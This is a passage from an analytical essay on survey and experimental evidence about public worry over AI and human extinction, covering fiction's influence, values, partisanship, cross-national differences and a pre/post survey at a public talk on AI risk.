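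Images may have more influence when the accompanying text supports the same interpretation. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) paired short texts with pictures in a nationally representative online survey, and asked about developing, funding and banning AI. Some pictures showed friendly helper robots, and others showed film villains such as Skynet, the military network in *The Terminator*. According to Brewer and colleagues' later summary, support for AI was highest among people who saw a friendly robot with a text about social progress, and lowest among those who saw a villain with a text about technology getting out of control. These two groups differed in both text and picture, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the picture contributed.

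Reminding people of films they have already seen can also affect their views, but apparently only for some people. The political science site Good Authority describes an experiment by Young and Carpenter with 1,000 Americans. Half were asked which Hollywood films they had seen, including several about killer robots, before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and the other half were asked afterwards. Answering the film questions first made a difference only among people steeped in science fiction.

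This is a good test of whether easily recalled examples influence people's answers, because the researchers randomised the reminder. But since they couldn't randomise people's earlier years of viewing, the response among heavy viewers is harder to explain. The films may have influenced them over time, as cultivation theory would predict, or people who watch many such films may react differently to being reminded of them. Another limitation is that the study measured support for a kind of weapon, which people can oppose on moral grounds without expecting it to escape human control.

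Documentaries might affect worry about superintelligence more directly than fiction, since they make claims about the real world. *The AI Doc* (2026) follows its co-director Daniel Roher as he tries to understand AI before the birth of his child. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) describes a screening followed by a panel discussion. Asking such an audience whether they were worried wouldn't show the film's effect, because people who chose to come may already have been worried.

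A proper test would recruit people first, then randomly assign half to watch the documentary and half to watch one on another subject. It would also need far more people than Appel and colleagues had. With 28 viewers per film, the rule of thumb implies that they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people per group. The researchers would also have to question participants again months later to find out whether the effect had lasted.

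## Do values, politics and religion predict worry about AI?

In the United States, people's values predict whether they expect to benefit from AI and whether they want the government to regulate it. Political ideology barely predicted worry about human extinction by AI in 2023, but by September 2026 liberals were clearly more worried than conservatives. Even then, ideology explained only about 3% of the variation in that worry. All of this evidence is correlational.

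### Four values and five attitudes in 2021

The most detailed American study of values and AI, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023), dates from spring 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT. It surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 students who had recently taken a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech. Before mentioning AI, the researchers measured four values with four statements each.

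| Value | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Individualism | People should look after themselves, without help or interference from society |
| Egalitarianism | Wealth, power and status should be more equal between groups |
| General risk aversion | The person avoids risks in everyday life |
| Techno-scepticism | The person is uneasy about new technology and distrusts its developers |

The first two come from scales used to test cultural cognition. Participants then read a short definition of AI, with examples such as spam filters and the diagnosis of skin cancer. They rated whether AI would benefit them personally and benefit society, whether people should use it and manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it. None of these questions was about superintelligence or worry.

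The researchers connected the answers in a structural equation model, a set of regressions that a computer fits together. In outline:

perceived benefit = demographic traits + values + other influences

support = demographic traits + values + perceived benefit + other influences

Each trait and value has its own weight. The demographic traits include age, gender, education, income and political orientation. To find out how much the values mattered, the researchers removed them from both lines and refitted the model. In another version, they kept the values but removed perceived benefit from the second line. The table shows R² for the general public.

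| Attitude | Full model | Without values | Without the link from benefit to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 0.274 | 0.134 | 0.552 |
| AI will benefit society | 0.262 | 0.110 | 0.544 |
| People should use AI | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.774 |
| People should manage AI carefully | 0.235 | 0.090 | 0.220 |
| The government should regulate AI | 0.201 | 0.084 | 0.190 |

Beyond what political orientation and the other traits already predict, the values explain a further 14% of the variance in perceived personal benefit (0.274 − 0.134 = 0.14) and about 12% in views on government regulation. These are large figures for attitude research.

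Values may matter a great deal for support for using AI, even though it looks like an exception because removing them lowers R² by only 0.009. People who expect AI to benefit them usually want people to use it, and the model without values still includes that link. That model is worse at predicting who will expect a benefit, but it uses people's actual answers about benefits to predict their support, so those predictions are almost as good as before.

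A simplified case shows why. Suppose values affect perceived benefit with a weight of 0.4, and perceived benefit affects support with a weight of 0.7, everything being in standard deviations. Values have no other effect on support. Then:

R² for support, with or without values in the model = 0.7² = 0.49

variance in support that traces back to values = (0.4 × 0.7)² ≈ 0.08

Removing the values would not change R², although they account for 8% of the variance in support. In the real data, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that perceived benefit mediated about half of the total effect of values and demographic traits on support for using AI.

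The high R² for support may also arise partly because the questions about expected benefit and support are nearly the same. The model treats expected benefit as a cause of support, but if people rely on the affect heuristic, a single feeling about AI could produce both answers.

In the last column, removing the link between perceived benefit and support raises R² from 0.470 to 0.774. In an ordinary regression, removing a predictor never raises R². The likely reason for the rise is that the model must still reproduce the strong correlation between perceived benefit and support, and without the link it can do so only by exaggerating the effects of values and demographic traits on both. This version fits the data worse overall despite its higher R². O'Shaughnessy and colleagues advise caution about the R² for support for use even in the full model.

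The study shows that values predict attitudes to AI, but not that they predict them better than knowledge does. Some of the techno-scepticism statements are close to the attitudes they are supposed to predict. Someone who agrees that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" has already said much of what she thinks about AI, and the R² figures don't show how much of the values' contribution comes from this scale. The researchers also asked people how familiar they were with AI but left familiarity out of the model. If techno-sceptics know less about AI, some of the 14% could be due to knowledge.

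### Egalitarians who liked AI

In 2021, people with more egalitarian values expected more personal benefit from AI and were more supportive of its use, even though egalitarians tend to be wary of new technologies. Individualists and people who avoided risks were also more supportive. Only techno-scepticism predicted less support.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to be fairer than the people currently in charge. A computer that screens job applications, for example, has no personal connections to the applicants. AI developers were already worried that such systems could reproduce discrimination, but many people may not have heard about this concern.

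How the researchers measured values may be part of the explanation. They used only positively worded statements for individualism and egalitarianism, because reversed statements had worked badly in pilot surveys. People who score high on one of these values usually score low on the other, but a respondent who agrees with almost anything would score high on both, and might also give favourable answers about AI. The two values were indeed less opposed among the public than among the students. Excluding inattentive people removed most of that difference but hardly changed the main results, so careless answers probably don't explain the whole pattern.

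The link between values and support also depended on what the AI was for. Conservatives were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of using it in autonomous weapons and to predict where crimes will occur. Egalitarian members of the public tended to support AI weapons, while egalitarian students tended to oppose them. Values may affect which uses of AI people support, depending on who would use it and against whom, but they don't seem to produce a fixed opinion of AI in general.

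The students supported the use of AI much more than the public did, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale. Their values do not neatly explain this gap. The students were less techno-sceptical and more egalitarian, which went with more support among the public, but they were also less individualistic and less averse to risk, which went with less. The two groups hardly differed on government regulation (0.02 points).

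### How liberals became more worried than conservatives

In 2021, conservatives saw less benefit in AI than liberals did, yet they were less keen on regulating it. Worry about extinction from AI was about as common among all adults in April 2026 (45%, according to YouGov's *AI* (2026)) as it had been three years earlier in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a survey of 20,810 people.

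Liberals have since become more worried than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 8 points.

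General worry about AI showed a different trend, with Republicans and Democrats level in June 2025, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which reproduces Pew Research Center results. Republicans had been more worried since 2021, but their concern about AI in daily life fell by 9 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. Concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

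YouGov found that by early 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans that "a technology" would end the human race, though the question did not specify AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap in September 2026 on whether AI's risks are "very serious".

For two groups of equal size, the variance explained by belonging to one or the other is:

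R² = gap² ÷ (4 × average × (1 − average)).

The table applies this to each poll. It leaves out moderates and independents, whose inclusion would usually make R² smaller.

| Date | Attitude | Republicans or conservatives | Democrats or liberals | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (party) | 59% | 46% | 1.7% |
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race (ideology) | 45% | 42% | 0.1% |
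| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (party) | 50% | 51% | 0.0% |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race (party) | 37% | 46% | 0.8% |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race (ideology) | 44% | 61% | 2.9% |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious (party) | 29% | 53% | 6.0% |

Liberals are 17 points more likely than conservatives to worry about extinction, but this difference explains only 3% of the variance in that worry. More than four in ten conservatives are worried, and nearly four in ten liberals are not.

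The change among liberals may be very recent. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), about 27% of adults called themselves liberal, so a 19-point rise among liberals would by itself add about 5 points to the national figure. But the national figure in April 2026 was about the same as in 2023. Either most of the rise among liberals came after April, or other Americans had become less worried by then.

The Clearer Thinking study is also consistent with a late change. In October 2025, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on participants' average concern about 16 problems with AI, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. With about 400 participants, the study could reliably detect a correlation of about 0.14 or more. The ideological gap of September 2026 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, so the study would probably have detected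 a gap that wide. However, liberals and conservatives might differ less on an average that includes deepfakes and job losses than on a question about extinction.

### Familiarity, party loyalty and distrust of companies

Familiarity may not explain why conservatives are calm about AI, because they don't use it more than liberals on every measure. In March 2026, YouGov found that 71% of very liberal Americans had used AI at some point, compared with 61% of very conservative ones. But only 18% of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative.

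Regular users were also much less gloomy. Only 26% of them expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 51% of occasional users and about 61% of people who had never used it. These figures are enough to calculate what each political group would expect if nothing but use mattered:

very liberal: 0.18 × 26% + 0.53 × 51% + 0.29 × 61% ≈ 49%

very conservative: 0.28 × 26% + 0.33 × 51% + 0.39 × 61% ≈ 48%

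Differences in use would therefore produce a gap of only one or two points. Very conservative people are more likely to use AI regularly but also more likely never to have tried it, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Familiarity may even increase worry about extinction rather than reduce it, since frequent users were more worried than non-users in YouGov's 2023 poll. Use is a poor measure of knowledge, though, so these figures can't rule out that liberals and conservatives know different things about AI.

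The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports both party and AI use for the same 1,320 adults, so the two can be compared directly. In June and July 2026, 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. The table shows roughly how much of the variance in two attitudes each predictor explained, calculated from the published percentages.

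| Attitude | Party | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over the next ten years | 0.5% | 3% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 5% | 0.6% |

People's use of AI predicted their expectations of it better than party did, but party better predicted what they wanted from the government. Among Democrats, 80% thought the government had done too little, compared with 58% of Republicans. Similarly, in the 2021 result, political orientation and individualism were more closely related to support for regulation than perceived benefit was. Some of the disagreement over AI policy probably comes from an older disagreement about government.

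These percentages are all small, but even people's own earlier answers predict their later ones imperfectly. Most participants in the Annenberg survey were interviewed twice, about four months apart, and their two answers on AI's impact had a correlation of 0.64. Their spring answers therefore explain only about 41% of the variance in their summer answers.

Party cues may also cause the split over extinction. These are signals, often politicians' statements, from which supporters learn their party's position. A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 shows how quickly a new question about AI can divide the parties. Anthropic wanted to stop the military from using its tools for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In YouGov's March poll, Democrats favoured letting AI companies restrict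 military use by 64% to 10%, and Republicans favoured letting the military use the tools as it liked by 47% to 24%. The 40-point gap in support for the companies gives an R² of about 16%, more than five times the figure for ideology and extinction.

Hardly anyone would have had a settled opinion on such contracts a few months earlier, so party cues probably influenced the answers. But people could also have based their answers on their existing views of the armed forces and the president.

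Cues from politicians only partly explain the split between liberals and conservatives over extinction. The president opposes a slowdown, so Republicans who follow him should have become less worried. Their general worry did fall between 2023 and 2025, but conservatives' worry about extinction did not change. Alarming news may have made conservatives more worried while their own politicians made them less so. Among liberals, the news and opposition to the president would both have increased worry. This is a guess, but it would explain why only liberals became more worried about extinction.

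A Quinnipiac University poll found in September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust that widespread must include many Republicans, so it explains Americans' general worry about AI better than it explains why liberals worry more than conservatives. The Pentagon dispute also complicates the idea that liberals fear AI because they dislike the industry, since most Democrats supported a company's right to set limits.

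The theory of cultural cognition can explain why people who dislike regulation might doubt that AI is dangerous, and the polls from 2026 fit this. But in 2023 conservatives were no less worried about extinction than liberals. Because people's values change slowly, the theory can explain this change only if something made AI a political subject between 2023 and 2026.

Some of the change may also reflect who calls themselves liberal. YouGov surveyed different people each time, and young adults, who lean liberal, have become more worried. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, compared with a rise from 43% to 59% among those 65 and over. Age alone can hardly account for 19 points, but a survey that followed the same people would show how much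 it contributed. To test party cues directly, researchers could show everyone the same warning about superintelligence, attribute it at random to a Democrat or a Republican, and compare how worried each party's supporters became.

### Spirituality, gender and a general tendency to worry

In the Clearer Thinking study, spirituality had a correlation of 0.20 with worry about superintelligence. This is an R² of 4%, slightly more than ideology explained in YouGov's latest poll. With so many traits and concerns to compare, some correlations will look impressive by chance. This is probably not one of them, because if spirituality and worry were unrelated, a sample of 400 would show a correlation of 0.20 or more only about once in 16,000 tries.

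It is unclear why spiritual people worry more. They may find it easier to believe that a machine could have a mind of its own, or they may feel that a superior machine threatens something sacred about humans. The study also included religion, but only spirituality and being a woman had more than a negligible link with overall concern, and both links were modest. Believing in a higher power may therefore relate to worry about AI differently than belonging to a church does.

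Religious belief could raise or lower worry about extinction from AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 44% for AI. People who expect God to end the world may find extinction easy to imagine, but they may also doubt that AI could cause it first.

Women are more negative about AI than men. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 50% of women and 40% of men expected AI's effects on society to be negative, and 27% of women and 19% of men said they felt scared. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 48% of women and 38% of men thought AI's effects on society had been negative so far. The ten-point gaps on the two questions about society mean that gender explains about 1% of the variation in answers to each (R² ≈ 0.01), and neither question is about extinction.

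Men's greater use of AI may explain part of this gap. When YouGov asked about particular uses in 2025, men and women differed by at most about 14 points. For example, 38% of men and 24% of women had used AI to amuse themselves. In the March 2026 poll, negative expectations were 35 points less common among regular users than among non-users. If the share of regular users were 14 points higher among men than women, and the share of non-users 14 points lower, this would produce a gap of 0.14 × 35 ≈ 5 points, about half the gap YouGov found. This estimate assumes that using AI makes people more positive, but people who are already positive may use it more.

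General risk aversion, the measure closest to a personality trait in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' study, was associated with more support for AI. Avoiding everyday risks, for example by wearing a cycle helmet, may have little to do with fear of a catastrophe that no individual can avoid, such as human extinction.

A tendency to worry about catastrophes in general looks more promising. YouGov's 2023 poll asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, including nuclear weapons, AI and an alien invasion. One American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine, and 17% were not concerned about any. Suppose that half of Americans worried about each cause and that the worries were unrelated. The share worried about all nine would be:

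0.5⁹ ≈ 0.2%.

The real share was about fifty times as high. Many people therefore seem to worry about everything on the list or nothing on it, though some may have given the same answer nine times to finish sooner. Either way, people's stated fear of extinction by AI may reflect how they respond to catastrophes or questionnaires more than what they think of AI. Researchers could separate the two by checking whether spirituality, ideology and knowledge still predict worry about AI among people who are equally worried about the other eight causes.

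## Do attitudes differ between countries because of culture?

People in Asia tend to be less concerned about AI than people in Europe and North America. Culture may be part of the reason, but Asian and Western countries also differ in income, political system, trust in government and how people answer surveys. Most of the international surveys below asked about AI in general, so they are weak evidence on whether some cultures fear superintelligence more than others.

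### Where people are most concerned

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, conducted between January and June 2025. Pew asked the same question about AI in daily life as in its American polls, with the same three possible answers. The table shows ten of the countries. Its last two columns give the share who had heard or read a lot about AI and the share who trusted their own country to regulate it effectively.

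| | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | Heard a lot | Trust own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 45% | 37% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 44% | 65% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 22% | 36% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 34% | 22% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 53% | 41% |
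| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 17% | 46% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% | 55% |

The gaps between countries look large, but most of the disagreement is between people who live in the same country. Across all 25 countries, the share who were more concerned has an average of 35% and a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. The share of the variance that a person's country explains is therefore roughly:

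R² = 0.095² ÷ (0.35 × 0.65) ≈ 0.04.

That 4% includes every kind of national difference, from culture and income to how interviewers asked the question. Culture could also explain some differences within countries, for example between religious groups.

People tend to be more concerned in countries where more of the population has heard a lot about AI. The correlation across the 25 countries is 0.36, but with so few countries the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.66. Within many countries, however, people who have heard a lot about AI tend to be less concerned than those who have heard less. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

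Both patterns can be real because countries with high awareness differ from the others in many ways. Awareness tends to be higher in richer countries (its correlation with GDP per person is 0.81), where people may have other reasons to worry, such as having more office jobs that AI could do. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a Gallup survey, in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful. Neither survey shows that hearing about AI or using it makes a person worry.

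Whether a country looks optimistic or pessimistic also depends on the question asked. In Pew's 2025 survey, excited people outnumbered concerned ones only in Israel and South Korea. Yet *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. The two surveys' results are more consistent on which countries worry most, since *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also reports high levels of worry in Western countries.

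### Predicting who thinks AI is good for humanity

The latest round of the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, included a question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 countries. Of these, 19,389 said AI was good and 14,414 said it was bad, while most of the rest had never heard of AI or didn't know. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would presumably answer "bad", but people who merely dislike chatbots might too.

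The researchers trained a computer model to predict people's answers from 287 other survey items. The model consists of many small decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The researchers tested the model on people whose answers they hadn't used to build it, because a model with so many items can fit chance patterns in its training data that don't hold for anyone else.

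They measured the model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who said AI was good than to a randomly chosen person who said it was bad. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. This model's AUC was 0.769, so it ranked about 77% of such pairs correctly. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, that corresponds to an R² of about 0.21.

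The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology were making the world better or worse. But when Flanders and Nungsari removed this item and retrained the model, the AUC fell only to 0.747, meaning the model ranked about 75 pairs in 100 correctly instead of 77. This is equivalent to R² falling from about 0.21 to 0.18.

The drop is small because other items contain much of the same information. People who are optimistic about science may also be more educated or more willing to let experts make decisions, and both predicted favourable views of AI. The science question also overlaps with the question about AI, which may help explain why it ranked first, but the model doesn't depend on that overlap for most of its accuracy.

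Optimism about science was also the most consistent predictor. The researchers built a separate model for each country ten times, using different parts of the data. Optimism about science was among the ten best predictors at least once in all 24 countries, and at least half the time in 20 of them. The next most consistent item, gender, was among the ten best at least half the time in only five countries.

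Other predictors varied much more between countries. When the researchers trained the model on 23 countries and tested it on the one left out, the average AUC was only 0.654. It was below 0.55, little better than guessing, in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. The attitudes that go with a favourable view of AI therefore seem to depend on the country. This could reflect culture, but a question's meaning can also change in translation.

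### Eleven groups with 13 points between them

The same study tested whether people with similar values share a view of AI. An algorithm sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, using 243 survey items, none of them about AI. The researchers then checked what each group thought of AI.

The most favourable group was secular, liberal about private choices such as sex and marriage, and relatively distrustful of institutions. In that group, 62.2% of those with a view said AI was good for humanity. In the least favourable group, which was religious and had restrictive views on family morality, 49.1% did. Despite this gap of 13.1 percentage points, membership of the 11 groups explains only 0.70% of the variance in individual answers.

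Both figures are correct because they answer different questions. The 13.1 points compare the two most extreme groups, while the variance depends on how far all the groups are from the average. Weighted by size, a typical group is only about 4.1 points away from the overall figure of 57.4%. So:

R² = 0.041² ÷ (0.574 × 0.426) ≈ 0.007.

If you had to guess each person's answer knowing nothing about them, you would say "good" every time and be right for 57.4% of people. Knowing each person's group would change your guess only for the least favourable group, where a bare majority said "bad", and you would be right about 0.2 percentage points more often.

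This is strong evidence that a person's broad identity doesn't decide what she thinks of AI. Every group contained many people on both sides, and attitudes didn't become steadily more or less favourable as groups became more secular. Three of the religious groups were about as favourable as the most favourable secular one, while a highly secular, cosmopolitan group was below average at 54.1%. The exact groups depend on the researchers' choices, but when the researchers rebuilt the groups with equal numbers of people from each country, group membership still explained only about 1% of the variance.

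Values may still matter despite this result. The model with 287 items, many of which measure values, did far better than the 11 groups, because sorting people into groups discards most of the differences between them. Optimism about science also predicted views of AI within most groups. In the highly secular, cosmopolitan group, people one standard deviation more optimistic about science were about 17 percentage points more likely to think AI was good, compared with about 5 points in a religious group whose members belonged to many associations.

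The result is also a poor test of cultural cognition, which is about groups that people recognise and want to belong to, such as political parties. The researchers call one of their groups "secular moderate pluralists", and hardly anyone thinks of themselves that way.

### Why are people in less democratic countries keener on AI?

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, combined an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. They compared national averages, not individuals, and found that people in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI. The link weakened but remained when they adjusted for other differences.

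| Differences adjusted for | Change in acceptance per point of democracy |
|---|---|
| None | −0.133 |
| Age, sex, education and GDP per person | −0.066 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 |
| All of these | −0.046 |

About two-thirds of the original link disappears after all the adjustments, and the rest is small but statistically significant. A country that scores five points higher on democracy is predicted to score about 0.23 points lower on the acceptance scale. The pattern also held when the researchers used democracy scores from 2017, so it can't be due only to AI's recent effects on democracy.

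AI literacy here was mostly self-reported, so the effect of adjusting for it is hard to interpret. If people in some countries tend to choose high ratings, they will seem both more literate in AI and more accepting of it. Adjusting for literacy would then partly remove differences in how people use rating scales rather than differences in knowledge.

Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live under opaque governments get used to unexplained decisions, and so object less to opaque machines. Howell (2025) mentions in *WEIRD?* that people may prefer a precise algorithm to inconsistent or corrupt officials. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Only this last explanation would mean that people's real attitudes differ less between countries than their answers do.

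The study also measured culture directly, using an index of how far a society values personal independence over loyalty to one's group. Among the 42 countries with data, people in more individualistic countries accepted AI less. After all the other adjustments, this link almost disappeared, while the link between democracy and acceptance remained. This counts against one common cultural explanation, but a single index leaves out most of what people mean by culture, including stories.

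Howell found that national income, education, democracy and being a Western country were each linked to less positive views of AI across 31 countries. These characteristics tend to go together, and a few dozen countries provide few examples of one without the others, which limits what we can learn about culture by comparing countries.

### Rebellious robots in the West and helpful ones in Asia

A popular explanation is that Westerners grew up with *The Terminator* while Asians grew up with friendly machines such as Astro Boy, the robot hero of Japanese comics. In an opinion piece for Asia Times, Jan Krikke traces Western fears of runaway AI to 1980s films and contrasts those fears with an Asian tendency to see AI as a tool. He also argues that classical Chinese thought ties intelligence to particular situations, while Western philosophy treats it as a property of an individual mind, which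 makes it easier to imagine a machine with a will of its own. The article gives no survey data.

The broad pattern fits this explanation. In Pew's 2025 survey, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI averaged 24% in the four Asian countries (Japan, South Korea, India and Indonesia) and 37% in the ten European ones. But Germans were hardly more concerned than the Japanese and much less than Italians, although Germans and Italians have seen many of the same films. Concern was also low in Nigeria, Turkey and Israel, which aren't known for stories about helpful robots. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Latin America as well as Asia were more likely to see AI as having more benefits than drawbacks, which an explanation that applies only to Asia can't account for.

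"Asia" may also be the wrong unit of comparison. Flanders and Nungsari grouped their 24 countries by people's values, again without using attitudes to AI. Japan, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand fell into the same group as the United States, Canada and Sweden. Bangladesh and Indonesia were with Egypt and Morocco, and Malaysia and Pakistan were with Nigeria and Peru. Stories could still differ between countries with similar values, but these results weaken the case for a single Asian outlook.

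Stories could still have some influence. If they lowered concern in Japan a little, other national differences could easily hide the effect. Hollywood films are popular in Asia too, so comparing East and West at best compares people who saw mostly frightening robots with people who saw both frightening and friendly ones.

### Income, jobs, trust and the middle answer

People in richer countries tend to be more concerned about AI. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries in Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries. This is possibly because people there have more to lose, while someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor may welcome medical advice from a machine. But income can't be the whole explanation, since people in Japan and South Korea, which are rich, are relatively calm,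 while people in Brazil, which is much poorer, are very concerned.

Economic expectations don't explain South Korea either. According to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the same survey, 76% of people in both South Korea and Australia expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, the highest share in any country surveyed. South Koreans were also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. Yet more South Koreans were excited than concerned about AI in daily life, while 53% of Australians were mainly concerned.

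Trust in government predicts concern better than awareness does. Across Pew's 25 countries in 2025, the share who trusted their own country to regulate AI correlated at −0.51 with the share who were more concerned than excited (R² of 26%). Greeks had the least trust and were among the most concerned, while Indians had the most trust and were among the least concerned. But Australians were very concerned despite having plenty of trust. The link may also run in the other direction, because people who like AI may think it needs little regulation and so trust their government to handle it.

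Some of the difference between countries may come from how people answer surveys. In South Korea 61% chose the middle answer and in Japan 55% did, compared with 38% in the United States. Leaving out everyone who chose it gives a different picture:

share concerned among those who chose a side = concerned ÷ (concerned + excited).

This is 83% in the United States, 64% in Japan, 63% in Germany, 58% in Sweden and 42% in South Korea. Japan's figure is now close to Germany's and Sweden's, but South Korea's is still much lower. However, the middle answer is not only a habit, since many people do have mixed feelings. About a quarter of Indians gave none of the three answers, so India's low figure for concern is partly due to people who expressed no view.

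Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in 2019 for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*. They warn that members of Indian online panels are especially likely to give answers they think will make a good impression. Online panels in developing countries also include too many city dwellers, who may be more enthusiastic about technology than the rest of the population. This could make people in poorer countries seem to like AI more than they do, including in the survey that Kiss and Rosa-García used.

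### How to separate the explanations

One way to remove a habit of answering is to ask about a familiar technology as well and compare the differences:

national difference in attitude to AI = (rating of AI − rating of familiar technology) in country A − (the same difference) in country B.

*AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compares attitudes to traffic cameras in China, Europe and the United States. People in all three places gave similar ratings to conventional cameras, but people in China were more accepting of AI-powered ones. A general habit of giving high ratings can't explain this difference, because it would have raised ratings in China for both types of camera.

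A habit of avoiding strong answers could still explain the difference. If conventional cameras got middling ratings everywhere and AI cameras got low ones, Chinese participants who avoided the ends of the scale would seem more accepting of AI cameras but not of conventional ones. Chinese participants did report smaller differences between the types of camera, which fits this explanation. Asking about a technology that nearly everyone dislikes would help test it, because people who avoid strong answers should rate that technology more favourably too.

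Researchers could also ask the same people about several dangers, since the explanations predict different patterns.

| If the gap between Asian and Western countries comes from | It should |
|---|---|
| Stories about robots | Be widest for machines escaping human control |
| Economic prospects | Be widest for jobs and wages |
| Trust in institutions | Shrink among people who trust their governments equally |
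| Habits of answering | Appear for unrelated subjects with the same answer options |

A poll by the research firm Public First comes closer to the first row than the other surveys do. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* (2026) reports that the poll covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, India, Indonesia, Vietnam and several Western countries, and that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. If stories of rebellion cause Western worry, such answers should be much rarer in Japan than in Britain, even among people who are equally worried about their jobs.

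Another test is to compare people who moved to Australia from Japan and from Italy as adults. They now live under the same government and in the same economy, but grew up with different stories. If the Japanese migrants were less worried about losing control of AI, and those who grew up with the most stories about friendly robots were the least worried, stories would be a much more plausible cause. This wouldn't be conclusive, because migrants differ from the people who stayed behind. An experiment that randomly assigned people in several countries to watch stories about friendly or rebellious robots would give better evidence of a story's effect, though it couldn't reproduce years of growing up with such stories.

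## Do arguments and events change people's minds?

A talk or a few headlines can make people think AI is more dangerous, at least immediately afterwards. The effect of real events is harder to measure. General concern about AI hardly changed between 2023 and June 2026. Worry about extinction may have risen slightly after incidents and warnings in the following months, but the polls can't show why.

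### An evening about extinction

In March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at a public book event at Harvard. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be well placed to interpret human values because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

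*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed the same anonymous survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with each answer counted as the midpoint of its range. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range afterwards, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%.

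People who had heard less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Had heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

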